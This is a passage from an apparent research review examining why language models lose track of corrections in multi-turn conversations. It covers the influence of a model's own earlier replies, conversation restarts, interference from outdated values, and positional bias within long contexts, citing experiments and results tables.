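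To estimate how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check GPT-5.2's replies for harmful carry-over. It found some in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind, the reply followed the plan or assumptions of an earlier answer at the expense of the user's latest instruction.

They then tested whether the transcript's length caused the copying. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 found no carry-over in any of the new replies. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the result was almost guaranteed because the mistakes were no longer there to copy. It also does not show that the new replies were good.

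In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text and called it "my earlier replies". The model evidently treats text in that position as its own, which may make it more likely to build on it.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a related test, in which changing the model's earlier replies in a failing conversation changed the outcome, even after controlling for length. Most of the failing conversations tested were sensitive to some change, but only certain replies in each one mattered. Deleting every reply therefore also removes those that did no harm.

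### When the earlier replies are needed

Sometimes the user's message makes no sense without the model's earlier reply. In one conversation, the model supplied a list of references and the user wrote "The second one is not working". If a placeholder replaces the list, the model cannot identify the reference. A request to make the opening of a story more inviting also depends on the earlier reply.

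Huang and colleagues compared replies written with and without the model's earlier answers. When the user was following up on something, the replies written without them won about 40% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. On new requests, the two kinds of reply did about equally well.

Sharded problems are unusual because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives this as the main reason results differ so much between studies. Omitting the model's replies can work as well as possible on such tasks, but it can score as low as 0% when later messages refer to those replies.

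*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* proposes using a separate analyser to work out the current request from the user's messages alone. If the analyser also saw the model's replies, it would pick up the same errors. Most of the benefit came from restating the request in full rather than from cutting out selected passages.

Removing too much may also make the user answer the same question twice. The method in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* therefore compares the burden of checking an old interpretation with the risks of keeping or removing it.

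### Restarting the conversation automatically

*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) restarts a conversation when the model's uncertainty rises sharply. It measures uncertainty with the same entropy formula as *Feedback Friction*, but applies it to the model's probabilities for the next token instead of to groups of answers, then averages the result over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there without the old replies.

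The reported gains on five of the tasks designed by Laban and colleagues are large. The table compares them with how often the system restarted. The last column assumes about six shards per question, the average Khalid and colleagues give.

| Model | Ordinary sharded score | Score with ERGO | Gain in points | Restarts per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 75.6 | 24.2 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 77.2 | 21.0 | 16 |
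| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 71.8 | 27.5 | 21 |
| Phi-4 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 22.8 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 50.9 | 22.1 | 120 |

The restarts cannot explain all of these gains. GPT-4o's score rose by 24 points, but the system restarted only about 12 times per 100 questions. Even if every restart had turned a complete failure into a success, the restarts would have added only about 12 points. The gains are also about the same size for all five models, although Llama 3.1 8B restarted ten times as often as GPT-4o.

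A more likely reason for much of the gain is that Khalid and colleagues copied the scores for ordinary conversations from the 2025 paper and compared them with new runs on a sample of the questions. For GPT-4o, they also used the August 2024 version of the model instead of the November 2024 version. Any difference between the two set-ups would count as a benefit of restarting.

Their tests of when to restart are more informative because they compare new runs with one another. On calls to software services, Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.5 points when the system restarted at moments of high uncertainty, 8.5 when it restarted every five shards and 4.5 when it restarted at random. The gains were smaller when the uncertainty threshold was so high that the system rarely restarted. This suggests that well-timed restarts help a weak model, though each test used only 50 questions per task.

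A restart can also lose information. Llama 3.1 8B had trouble rewriting requests that contained whole tables, and its score for table captions fell slightly, from 13.3 to 12.3.

### Planting mistakes in the transcript

Researchers can also test the explanation in the opposite direction, by adding mistakes to the model's replies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with no missing details and nothing to misinterpret. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total:

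Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D(kₜ)

where Sₜ is the total after turn t and D(kₜ) is the number for the word named at that turn.

The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, making a chosen share of the totals wrong, then checked its answer at turn 100. They counted that answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The models made new errors more often when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models performed much better with a long history when it was free of errors, and the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these got worse as the share of planted errors rose. A plausible reason is that the models learn to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and another mistake fits a transcript that is already full of them.

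Gemma 3 12B kept a correct total for longer when it was given only its most recent turns. Shortening the history works here because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely the case in a real conversation.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The 2025 sharding results seem to conflict with this, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 performed worse in multi-turn conversations, as the other models did. Reasoning could protect a model from a wrong total, which is easy to ignore when the task is clear, but not from an earlier guess about what the user wants, which may look like part of the task.

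More recent models also repeat planted mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a transcript in which the model had already answered a problem wrongly, then posed the same problem again. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% on programming problems after five wrong answers, and by 37% on geometry problems.

In tests of smaller models, one planted mistake lowered scores by 10 to 42%, and five lowered them by 24 to 62%. On difficult science questions with four options, after ten copies of a wrong answer, 75% to 99% of the models' wrong choices matched that answer, compared with the third expected if wrong choices were random.

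The researchers picked the planted option at random, so a lack of better answers cannot explain why the model repeats it, as it might in an ordinary chat. However, the user in these transcripts repeatedly asks the same question without objecting, and a model might reasonably treat that as a sign that the answer was acceptable. The experiment shows that earlier answers strongly influence later ones, but it does not test how that influence compares with a correction's.

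It also raises doubts about whether the pull depends on who wrote the answer. When the user suggested the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 45% in programming and 39% in geometry, slightly more than when the same answer appeared as the model's own. On controversial claims, however, the models switched sides more often when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer (28% of replies) than when the user expressed it (18%). Nam and colleagues conclude that bad material in the context is harmful whether it comes from the user or the model.

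### How much the replies explain

The experiments that change or remove replies show that a model's own text causes some of its failures. But removing the replies from sharded math problems restored only part of the lost accuracy, so these experiments do not support the figure of 70 to 90%.

The recap experiment with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much the model's earlier answers matter. Repeating all the facts in a final message closed 55% of the gap between its sharded score and its score with the same facts in a single message. The remaining 14 points must come from something in the earlier conversation, most likely the model's wrong answers. The full effect of those answers could be larger, because the final message may also have helped the model overcome some of them, or smaller, because the user's scattered messages were still in the conversation.

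No comparable estimate exists for the models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the removal experiments described here, and in real conversations it generally did better with its earlier replies than without them. The *SpecPath* results, which come from coding agents that had no earlier code to build on, fit the first explanation but cover only five tasks.

Some difficulties remain even without earlier replies from the model. In the onion problems, models lost accuracy even when the proposed change and the user's decision came in the same message as the task. Deleting the replies from Greta's conversation would still leave the user's original 20% in place.

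## Second explanation: old values interfere with new ones

According to the second explanation, the 20% and the 21% in Greta's conversation compete when the model writes its answer, so the model can pick the wrong one even if it has no earlier answer of its own to build on.

Psychologists have studied this kind of competition in people for about a century. In a typical experiment, a person learns to pair a cue with one word and later with another. Proactive interference is when the first word makes the second harder to recall, and retroactive interference is the reverse. In tests soon after learning, people usually have more trouble recalling the older word, though long practice with that word can reverse this.

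### A stream of updates

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted the method to language models. The model reads a list that repeatedly updates the values of the same items, then reports each item's latest value. For example, a hospital log might give blood pressure as 120, 128, 125, 131 and then 118, with other kinds of readings in between. A model that gives the current blood pressure as 131 instead of 118 shows proactive interference. Answering 128 instead of 120 when asked for the first reading would be retroactive interference.

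The main experiment had 46 items, such as "visual art" and "tools", with 3 to 400 values each. The models dated from May 2025 or earlier and ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell log-linearly, dropping by roughly the same number of points each time the number of values doubled. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one fell to zero at 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly.

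Most errors were older values of the right item. When there were few updates, the wrong answer was usually a value from just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, wrong answers came from earlier in the list. With the most updates, the models often gave values that had never appeared in the list, though many errors were still one of the first few values.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 items changed equally often, but the number the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two items, but less than 5% accurate when it had to report all 46. The text length and the number of old values were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the drop. The result mainly shows that reporting many items at once is hard.

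*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes better. In its simplest test, one item changes several times among unrelated lines, and the control is an equally long text in which the item never changes. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on the controls. When the item had eight old values, the model's accuracy was 51% in 20-line texts and 38% in 80-line texts. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right item. The old values caused the problem, and longer texts made it worse.

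### The first value or the latest

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of list to compare both types of interference. They gave 39 models 46 items with 3, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 300 values each, then asked for either the first or the latest value of every item. The list was the same for both questions.

With three values per item, average accuracy was about 94% for both the first value and the latest. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Accuracy for the first value also declined later, and was still 96% at 50 values and 73% at 100. This is the reverse of the usual human pattern, although the comparison is loose because a model can access the whole list when it answers, while a person in a memory experiment cannot.

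To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj calculated an endurance score for each question. If A(N) is the percentage of correct answers with N values per item, the score is the area

∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

A model that was always right would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, by an average of 69.5 points.

Some of the individual scores look wrong, though. GPT-5 and o1 both score 186.4 for the first value, but with 300 values per item, GPT-5 was right 38% of the time and o1 was right 100% of the time. If the score is the area under straight lines joining the six measurements, a model that ends at 38% can score at most about 182. Five models from three companies also share a score of 162.5.

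o1's score of 22.0 for the latest value is also odd. A model would get that score by being right every time with three values and wrong every time with ten or more. It is hard to believe that o1 could name the first value of all 46 items after 300 updates but not one latest value after ten. Its replies may have been cut off or unreadable to the scoring program. Wang and Sun had this problem with reasoning models, which used up their output limit before answering.

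Across all the models, 56.1% of the errors on the latest value were older values of the same item, and in 42.5% the model gave no value. The overall gap between the two questions is too large and too consistent to come from a few bad scores. Chattaraj and Raj also conclude that reasoning models are a poor fit for tracking information that changes, but their data do not support this well.

### Is it built into the architecture?

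Chattaraj and Raj trace the pattern to the transformer, the network design used by all the models they tested. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the first tokens are available to all the text that follows. This may give them extra influence.

The transformer design alone can't explain the gap between scores on the first and latest values, because the gap varies widely among transformers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on the first value and 170.3 on the latest, while GPT-5 scored 186.4 and 99.2. Several other Claude models also had small gaps. Training, or some detail of design that differs between transformers, must strongly affect the gap's size.

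The wrong answers are also weaker evidence of a pull towards the beginning than they seem. When each item had three values, wrong answers about the latest value had an average position of 0.12, on a scale from 0 for the start of the list to 1 for its end. But only the first two values can be wrong answers, and if they count as 0 and 0.5, picking between them at random would give an average of 0.25. With more updates, the average moved towards the middle, where random choices among many old values would put it.

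In other studies, models that answered wrongly tended to give a recent old value. In Guo and colleagues' simple tests with two old values, Qwen2.5-7B made 54 errors and gave the more recent old value every time. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and each wrong answer was one of the two most recent old values. Wang and Sun saw a similar pattern when there were few updates.

A model can also lose a preference for early values during training. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer to read short programs and report the value of a variable. The model guessed at first, then favoured early assignments, and finally learned a systematic method for finding the right value.

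What the architecture does ensure is that values compete. Guo and colleagues show this with a simplified one-layer network that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has relevance score c and the k old values have scores o₁ to oₖ, then

P(current) = e^c / (e^c + e^o₁ + … + e^oₖ)

If all five blood-pressure readings have the same score, the network copies the current one 20% of the time. If the current reading scores two points higher than the four old ones, the rate rises to 65%. With 99 old readings and the same two-point lead, the rate falls to 7%, because the old readings together receive more attention.

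*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) assumes that all the scores are about equal, which would make accuracy with n values roughly 1/n. With three values, accuracy would be 33%, far below the 94% that the 39 models averaged. Models have evidently learned to favour the latest value, so the question is how many old values it takes to outweigh that preference.

### What happens inside the model

A model that gives an old value may no longer represent the new one, or it may still represent the new one but fail to select it. To distinguish these cases, Guo and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 conversations in which a user repeatedly changes preferences for meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to those states, to identify the current preference out of 21 possible values.

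When Qwen answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama, the average was 82.2%. With randomly reassigned labels, the probe reached only 3 to 6%. The models therefore still contained information about the current preference, though a probe can find information that a model does not use.

Half of these conversations include an ambiguous late remark, such as "I am still thinking about vegan when I compare options for my meal style". Guo and colleagues count it as a mere mention, but a reader could take it as a change of mind. About 86% of the answers in which Qwen gave the old preference came from conversations with such a remark. When the remark instead said that the preference was "no longer current", Qwen's accuracy in those conversations rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 98.5%.

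Guo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a separate experiment with simple lists. For each of 120 lists that Qwen got wrong, they made a version with different names for the old values, which Qwen got right. They then copied parts of the network's state from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the model's preference shifted from the old value to the current one. Copying the state of late layers restored 78% of the difference, while copying early and middle layers had almost no effect.

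Copying only the old values' keys, the internal labels that attention uses to find relevant tokens, restored 49%. Copying the current value's key made the error worse. This is good evidence that Qwen fails because the old values match the question too well.

Models may not all fail in the same way. The share of Qwen's attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it answered with an old preference than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

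### From hundreds of updates to one correction

Greta changed one percentage once, and nobody revises 46 facts 300 times each in a chat, so the most extreme results from these experiments are weak evidence about ordinary corrections. Tests with one changing item and fewer updates are closer to Greta's case.

*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested whether small models could report the latest value of one person's mood, job, favourite colour or favourite animal after a series of updates. Each prompt was at most a few hundred tokens long. Qwen2.5-7B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32 values and 81% accurate with 64. Mistral 7B's accuracy was down to 44% with 16 values, and Phi-3.5-mini's was down to 62% with eight. Of the wrong answers, 99.9% were older values.

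They also tested a common way of shrinking a model to run on cheaper hardware, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This lowered accuracy at the same levels to 68%, 37% and 54% respectively. People who run compressed models on their own computers may therefore see more errors of this kind than they would expect from the standard benchmarks.

Interference does not begin at a fixed number of updates. Qwen2.5-7B handled 32 values in this test, but in the test by Guo and colleagues, where unrelated lines separated the updates, it answered correctly on only about half of the lists with eight old values.

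Newer and larger models have little trouble tracking a single changing item. Guo and colleagues gave five models conversations in which one record changed up to 256 times. After 256 changes, GPT-4o gave an old value in at least 31 of 36 cases, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Both reasoned before answering, so reasoning can help here, even though Wang and Sun found no general benefit in 2025.

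The same study tested decisions that depend on changing requirements, such as booking a venue after the budget and the number of guests have changed. Given 96 full histories each, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the best option 88 to 95 times. The other answers were cut off, missing or in the wrong format, and none was a readable choice based on an old requirement.

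Claude Sonnet 5, the model that used Greta's old percentage, ran at a high reasoning setting in the booking test. The updates in that test stated the new requirements outright, unlike Greta's confirmation.

Recent models do fail on much more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, then say which parcel was in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Claude's replies hit the length limit. Both models were always right when given the final contents of the slots.

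These failures look more like mistakes in a long calculation than like interference, because the answer never appears in the log. The wrong answers named parcels that had been in the slot earlier, but after so many moves, nearly all 16 parcels would have been there at some point.

Updates in ordinary conversation are also less regular than those in a list. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) found that frontier models were always right when updates followed a fixed pattern and the whole history was in the context. GPT-5.4 was right on 92% of 78 questions from a benchmark of longer conversations, in which people mention changes in passing.

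GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters and updated after each session. Often the notes had dropped the new fact altogether, so the error came from missing information rather than from competition between old and new values. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

The wording of a question can bring an old value back. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants that store facts about a user and look them up later. In one case, an assistant correctly said that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when the user asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, its memory search ranked the old Seattle memory first, and the highest-ranked Austin memory came tenth.

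Repeating an old value late in a conversation can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues moved a statement that a preference was out of date from early in the conversation to just before the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old preference 37% of the time, up from 15%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference with the statement in either position.

The first two explanations can overlap when a model repeats Greta's 20% in its replies, because each repetition puts another copy of the old value closer to the final question. But when the user only adds details, as in the snowball problem, any outdated values are the model's own guesses, so competition between the user's old and new values cannot explain the large losses in those conversations.

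### Can anything reduce the interference?

Telling a model to forget old values hardly helps. Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to an item shortly before its final updates. Accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, except in GPT-4.1 mini, which got worse. Errors now clustered around the instruction, and models often gave the values that came just before it. Asking the models to focus on what followed, or to say first where the answer would be, also helped little.

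Inserting a fake exchange partway through the list worked better. Wang and Sun added a question about the current values and a made-up reply from the model, then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With 150 values per item, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it had been with 30 to 45. The method makes everything before the exchange look finished, so it would be risky in a chat where the user still needs some of the earlier details.

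Other remedies change the model itself. Xie proposes adding a small network that detects outdated entries and reduces the attention they get. With this addition, a tiny transformer of about 793,000 parameters reached 99.5% accuracy with five values, 97% with ten and 16.5% with 30. Without it, the same transformer scored only 8% even with a single value, where nothing could interfere, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would affect a capable model.

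Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B to keep its notes up to date, which raised its score on the 78 questions from 9.0% to 16.7%, or six more correct answers. This result comes from a single training run.

Guo and colleagues redirected attention from the old values to the current one without retraining, and compared this with restating the current value before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in their preference conversations.

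| Model | No help | Current value restated | Attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 99.3 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 68.9 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 98.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 88.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 98.5 | 41.7 |

The strength of the redirection was fixed in advance for the last two models and adapted to each conversation for the others. Both methods rely on a program that has already identified the current value, and that program could answer the question itself. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that attention affects which value the model gives than as a practical fix.

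Restating the value takes no access to the model's internals, and it helped every model in the table.

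## How position in a long context affects what a model uses

Restating a value just before the question adds another copy of it and puts that copy at the end of the context. The copy's position may matter in itself, because a language model can use the same sentence well or badly depending on where it appears. A primacy effect gives extra influence to material at the start of the context, and a recency effect gives extra influence to material at the end. Strong primacy effects would be the simplest explanation for why an opening request might outweigh a later correction.

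### Moving the same text around

To isolate the effect of position, researchers keep the content fixed and move it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, give a prompt a question and K passages, only one of which contains the answer. If eₖ is a model's accuracy when that passage is in place k, the size of the position effect is

Δ = max eₖ − min eₖ

where the maximum and minimum run over the places tested. A model that ignored order would have a Δ close to zero.

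In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that didn't contain it. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

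| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U-shaped curve, high when the passage containing the answer is near the start or end of the context and low when it is in the middle. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, slightly more than it did when the passage containing the answer was tenth. People show a similar curve when they recall a list of words.

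The U-shaped performance curve was much shallower for two of the four models, and LongChat-13B did little better at the end than in the middle. The smallest Llama 2 model was biased only toward recent text, while the two larger ones were biased toward text at both the beginning and the end of the context.

Liu and colleagues also tried a task with almost no language in it, in which the model had to look up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, but a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. When the researchers put the requested code both before and after the list, the GPT-3.5-Turbo model got every answer right. Putting the question both before and after the passages hardly changed the pattern for the Wikipedia questions. Knowing the target in advance evidently helps more with exact matching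 than with judging which passage is relevant.

### What remains in current models

The models in that experiment are no longer in use. Li and colleagues repeated the design in October 2026 with 20 passages and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap in scores across answer positions (Δ) was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better when the answer was near either end. In Arabic, the gap was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

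Gaps of two or three points are hard to distinguish from chance, because Δ is the best of five scores minus the worst and would be positive from random variation alone. The test was also easier than the original in one respect, since the other 19 passages were random ones from the same dataset, not close matches for the question. But Liu and colleagues also tried random passages in 2023, and their models still did worse when the answer was in the middle, so the easier passages probably don't account for the whole improvement.

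Letting a model reason at length before answering flattened the curve further. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages or pick out the most relevant one.

The shape of the curve varies between models. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better when a fact was in the middle than when it was at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) surveys earlier work and describes some models as favouring the start and others the end, with context length and task also affecting the bias.

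Position still matters a great deal when the surrounding text resembles the part the model needs. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the task, a grade-school math problem, at either the end or the middle of a long context. They filled the rest with solved math problems, unanswered math problems or unrelated prose, and tested 50 problems in each condition.

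With solved problems as filler, the accuracy of an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% for problems at the end of a 64,000-token context to 8% for problems in the middle. Three of the four newer models lost at most four points in the same test. But with unanswered problems as filler, accuracy dropped sharply for all four newer models, even at 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved with unanswered filler.

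| Model | Task at the end | Task in the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |

A second copy in the middle helped less than a copy at the end, so repetition alone does not explain the recovery. A copy at the end was less reliable at 64,000 tokens. Of four older models that had lost accuracy in the middle of solved problems, two recovered fully and two remained 10 to 12 points short.

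Position alone does not explain these drops. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to a task in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the task was at the end. A model given dozens of unanswered problems may answer the wrong one, and the last is a likely choice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may be a better description than position. With unrelated prose as filler, three of the five older models stayed within four points of their end-of-context score at every length. Qwen2.5-7B was the clear exception, losing about 30 points in the longer contexts.

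### Why the two ends have an advantage

Some features of the transformer favour early tokens, and others favour later ones. Causal masking lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how this rule favours early tokens as layers accumulate.

If each token in a three-token text divides its attention equally among itself and any earlier tokens, the third token draws one third of its content from each token after one layer. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but half of the second token's content and a third of its own now come from the first. This raises the first token's share of the third to 61%, with 28% from the second and 11% from the third. After another layer, the first token's share is 79%. Its share grows because its content reaches the third token both directly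 and through the second.

In a network that consisted only of attention, this would continue without limit. If Pₜ(j) is the share of token j after t layers, Wu and colleagues prove that for every token after the first

Pₜ(j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, with ε small enough to keep the bracket positive. The bound shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later tokens, so in the end only the first token would count.

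Real models do not behave like that, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to residual connections. At each layer, a transformer adds the result of attention to what the token already held instead of replacing it. They represent a layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention shares, I leaves each token as it was, and λ is the weight given to attention. With λ at one half, the shares in the three-token example after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token keeps much of its own content, the first still gains from all the indirect routes, and the middle one loses to both. The result is a small U.

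Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer of real models and compared the predicted profile with how much each input token actually influenced the output. Across 30 model-dataset pairs, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, against 0.62 for the theory based on attention alone.

The last token also gains from position encodings, which tell the network how far apart two tokens are. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from a token's relevance score in proportion to its distance. A more common one, RoPE, rotates the internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, and under certain conditions this also weakens attention to distant tokens, though more gently. For a penalty of m per token and t layers, Wu and colleagues calculate that the greatest influence comes from a distance of about

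x = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With 32 layers and m at 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens back. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start. The formula leaves out residual connections and much else, so it is a better guide to the direction of these two effects than to the behaviour of any particular model.

Researchers disagree about how much of the U-shaped curve comes from this design and how much from training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls the curve structurally inevitable. It appears before training begins, and the dip in the middle grew relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps, though those steps are a tiny part of a model's training.

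Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, produced the U-shaped curve by varying the training tasks. Tasks that required recalling distant information led to primacy, tasks weighted towards recent information led to recency, and combining the two produced the full curve. Wu and colleagues' small networks also showed the U only when the training data favoured both the first and last positions.

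Both accounts can be true if the model's design creates an initial tendency that training can strengthen or largely remove. A stronger role for design would be hard to reconcile with the nearly flat results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

### Attention to the first token is not obedience to the first message

Language models also direct a large share of their attention to the first token, often regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. This finding sounds like direct evidence that early prompts dominate.

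*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a reason why the attention sink is at the first token. Under causal masking, every later token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself, so attention never changes it. This makes it a convenient place to put surplus attention, since each token's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), sending the surplus to a sink keeps the network from blending its tokens together too much.

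*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the attention sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to three interacting components. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks even though they lack at least one of these components, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism produces all attention sinks.

A large share of attention need not carry much information. What token t receives from an attention step is

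oₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼvⱼ

where aₜⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, and vⱼ is the value vector, the content that token j passes on. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Suppose the first token gets 80% of the attention but its value vector has a length of 0.05, while the other vectors have a length of 1. The first token then contributes 0.04, and the others together can contribute up to 0.2.

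The sink is also in the wrong place to represent the user's first request, because a chat transcript usually opens with a special marker or the developer's standing instructions. In models whose training always put a start marker first, removing the marker made the sink disappear instead of moving to the first word of the text.

Measures like the one Herasimchyk and colleagues used show how much the output depends on a token, but not whether the model follows the instruction containing that token. For example, a reply that says "you first said 20%, so I have changed it to 21%" depends heavily on both numbers but follows only the second.

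### Early, middle and late turns

The summary task in the 2025 sharding experiment is close to a test of position within a conversation. In each turn, the user supplied two new documents and asked for an updated summary. The documents were assigned to turns at random. Because the summaries had to cite their sources, Laban and colleagues could identify which turns the model was using.

Models cited documents from the first and last turns more often than those from the turns in between. In the second summary, 48% of the citations went to documents from the first turn and 49% to those from the second. In the eighth, 20% went to documents from turn 8 and 8% to those from turns 2 and 3. An even spread across the eight turns would have given each about 12.5%.

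Turn 8's documents received more than their share, even though they had appeared in no previous summary, while turns 2 and 3 did badly despite being early. A simple rule that early prompts win would predict the opposite.

The first turn's advantage may also have another cause. By turn 8 the model had already written seven summaries, and the first could cite only the first two documents. If the model built each summary on the previous one, those citations would carry over through contextual inertia, regardless of where the documents appeared in the context. Repeating the count with the model's earlier summaries removed would separate the two causes. The figures are averages over all 15 models, and the stronger models generally showed a weaker effect.

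In the same task, an opening instruction became less effective in conversation. It limited each summary to 300 words. Models largely kept to the limit when they received all the documents at once, but they often exceeded it in the conversations, and Laban and colleagues had to trim the summaries before scoring them.

### Remarks that fade

Newer models also miss early instructions, particularly when the user mentions them only in passing. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one conversation, the user complains that the couch is covered in cat hair. After dozens of turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers that are easy to keep at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a list that includes them fails.

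GPT-5.5 scored highest on the 34 tasks of this kind, with 71.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.2%, Grok 4.5 48.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 19.2%. A response that missed the central point scored zero, and other responses earned partial credit for details.

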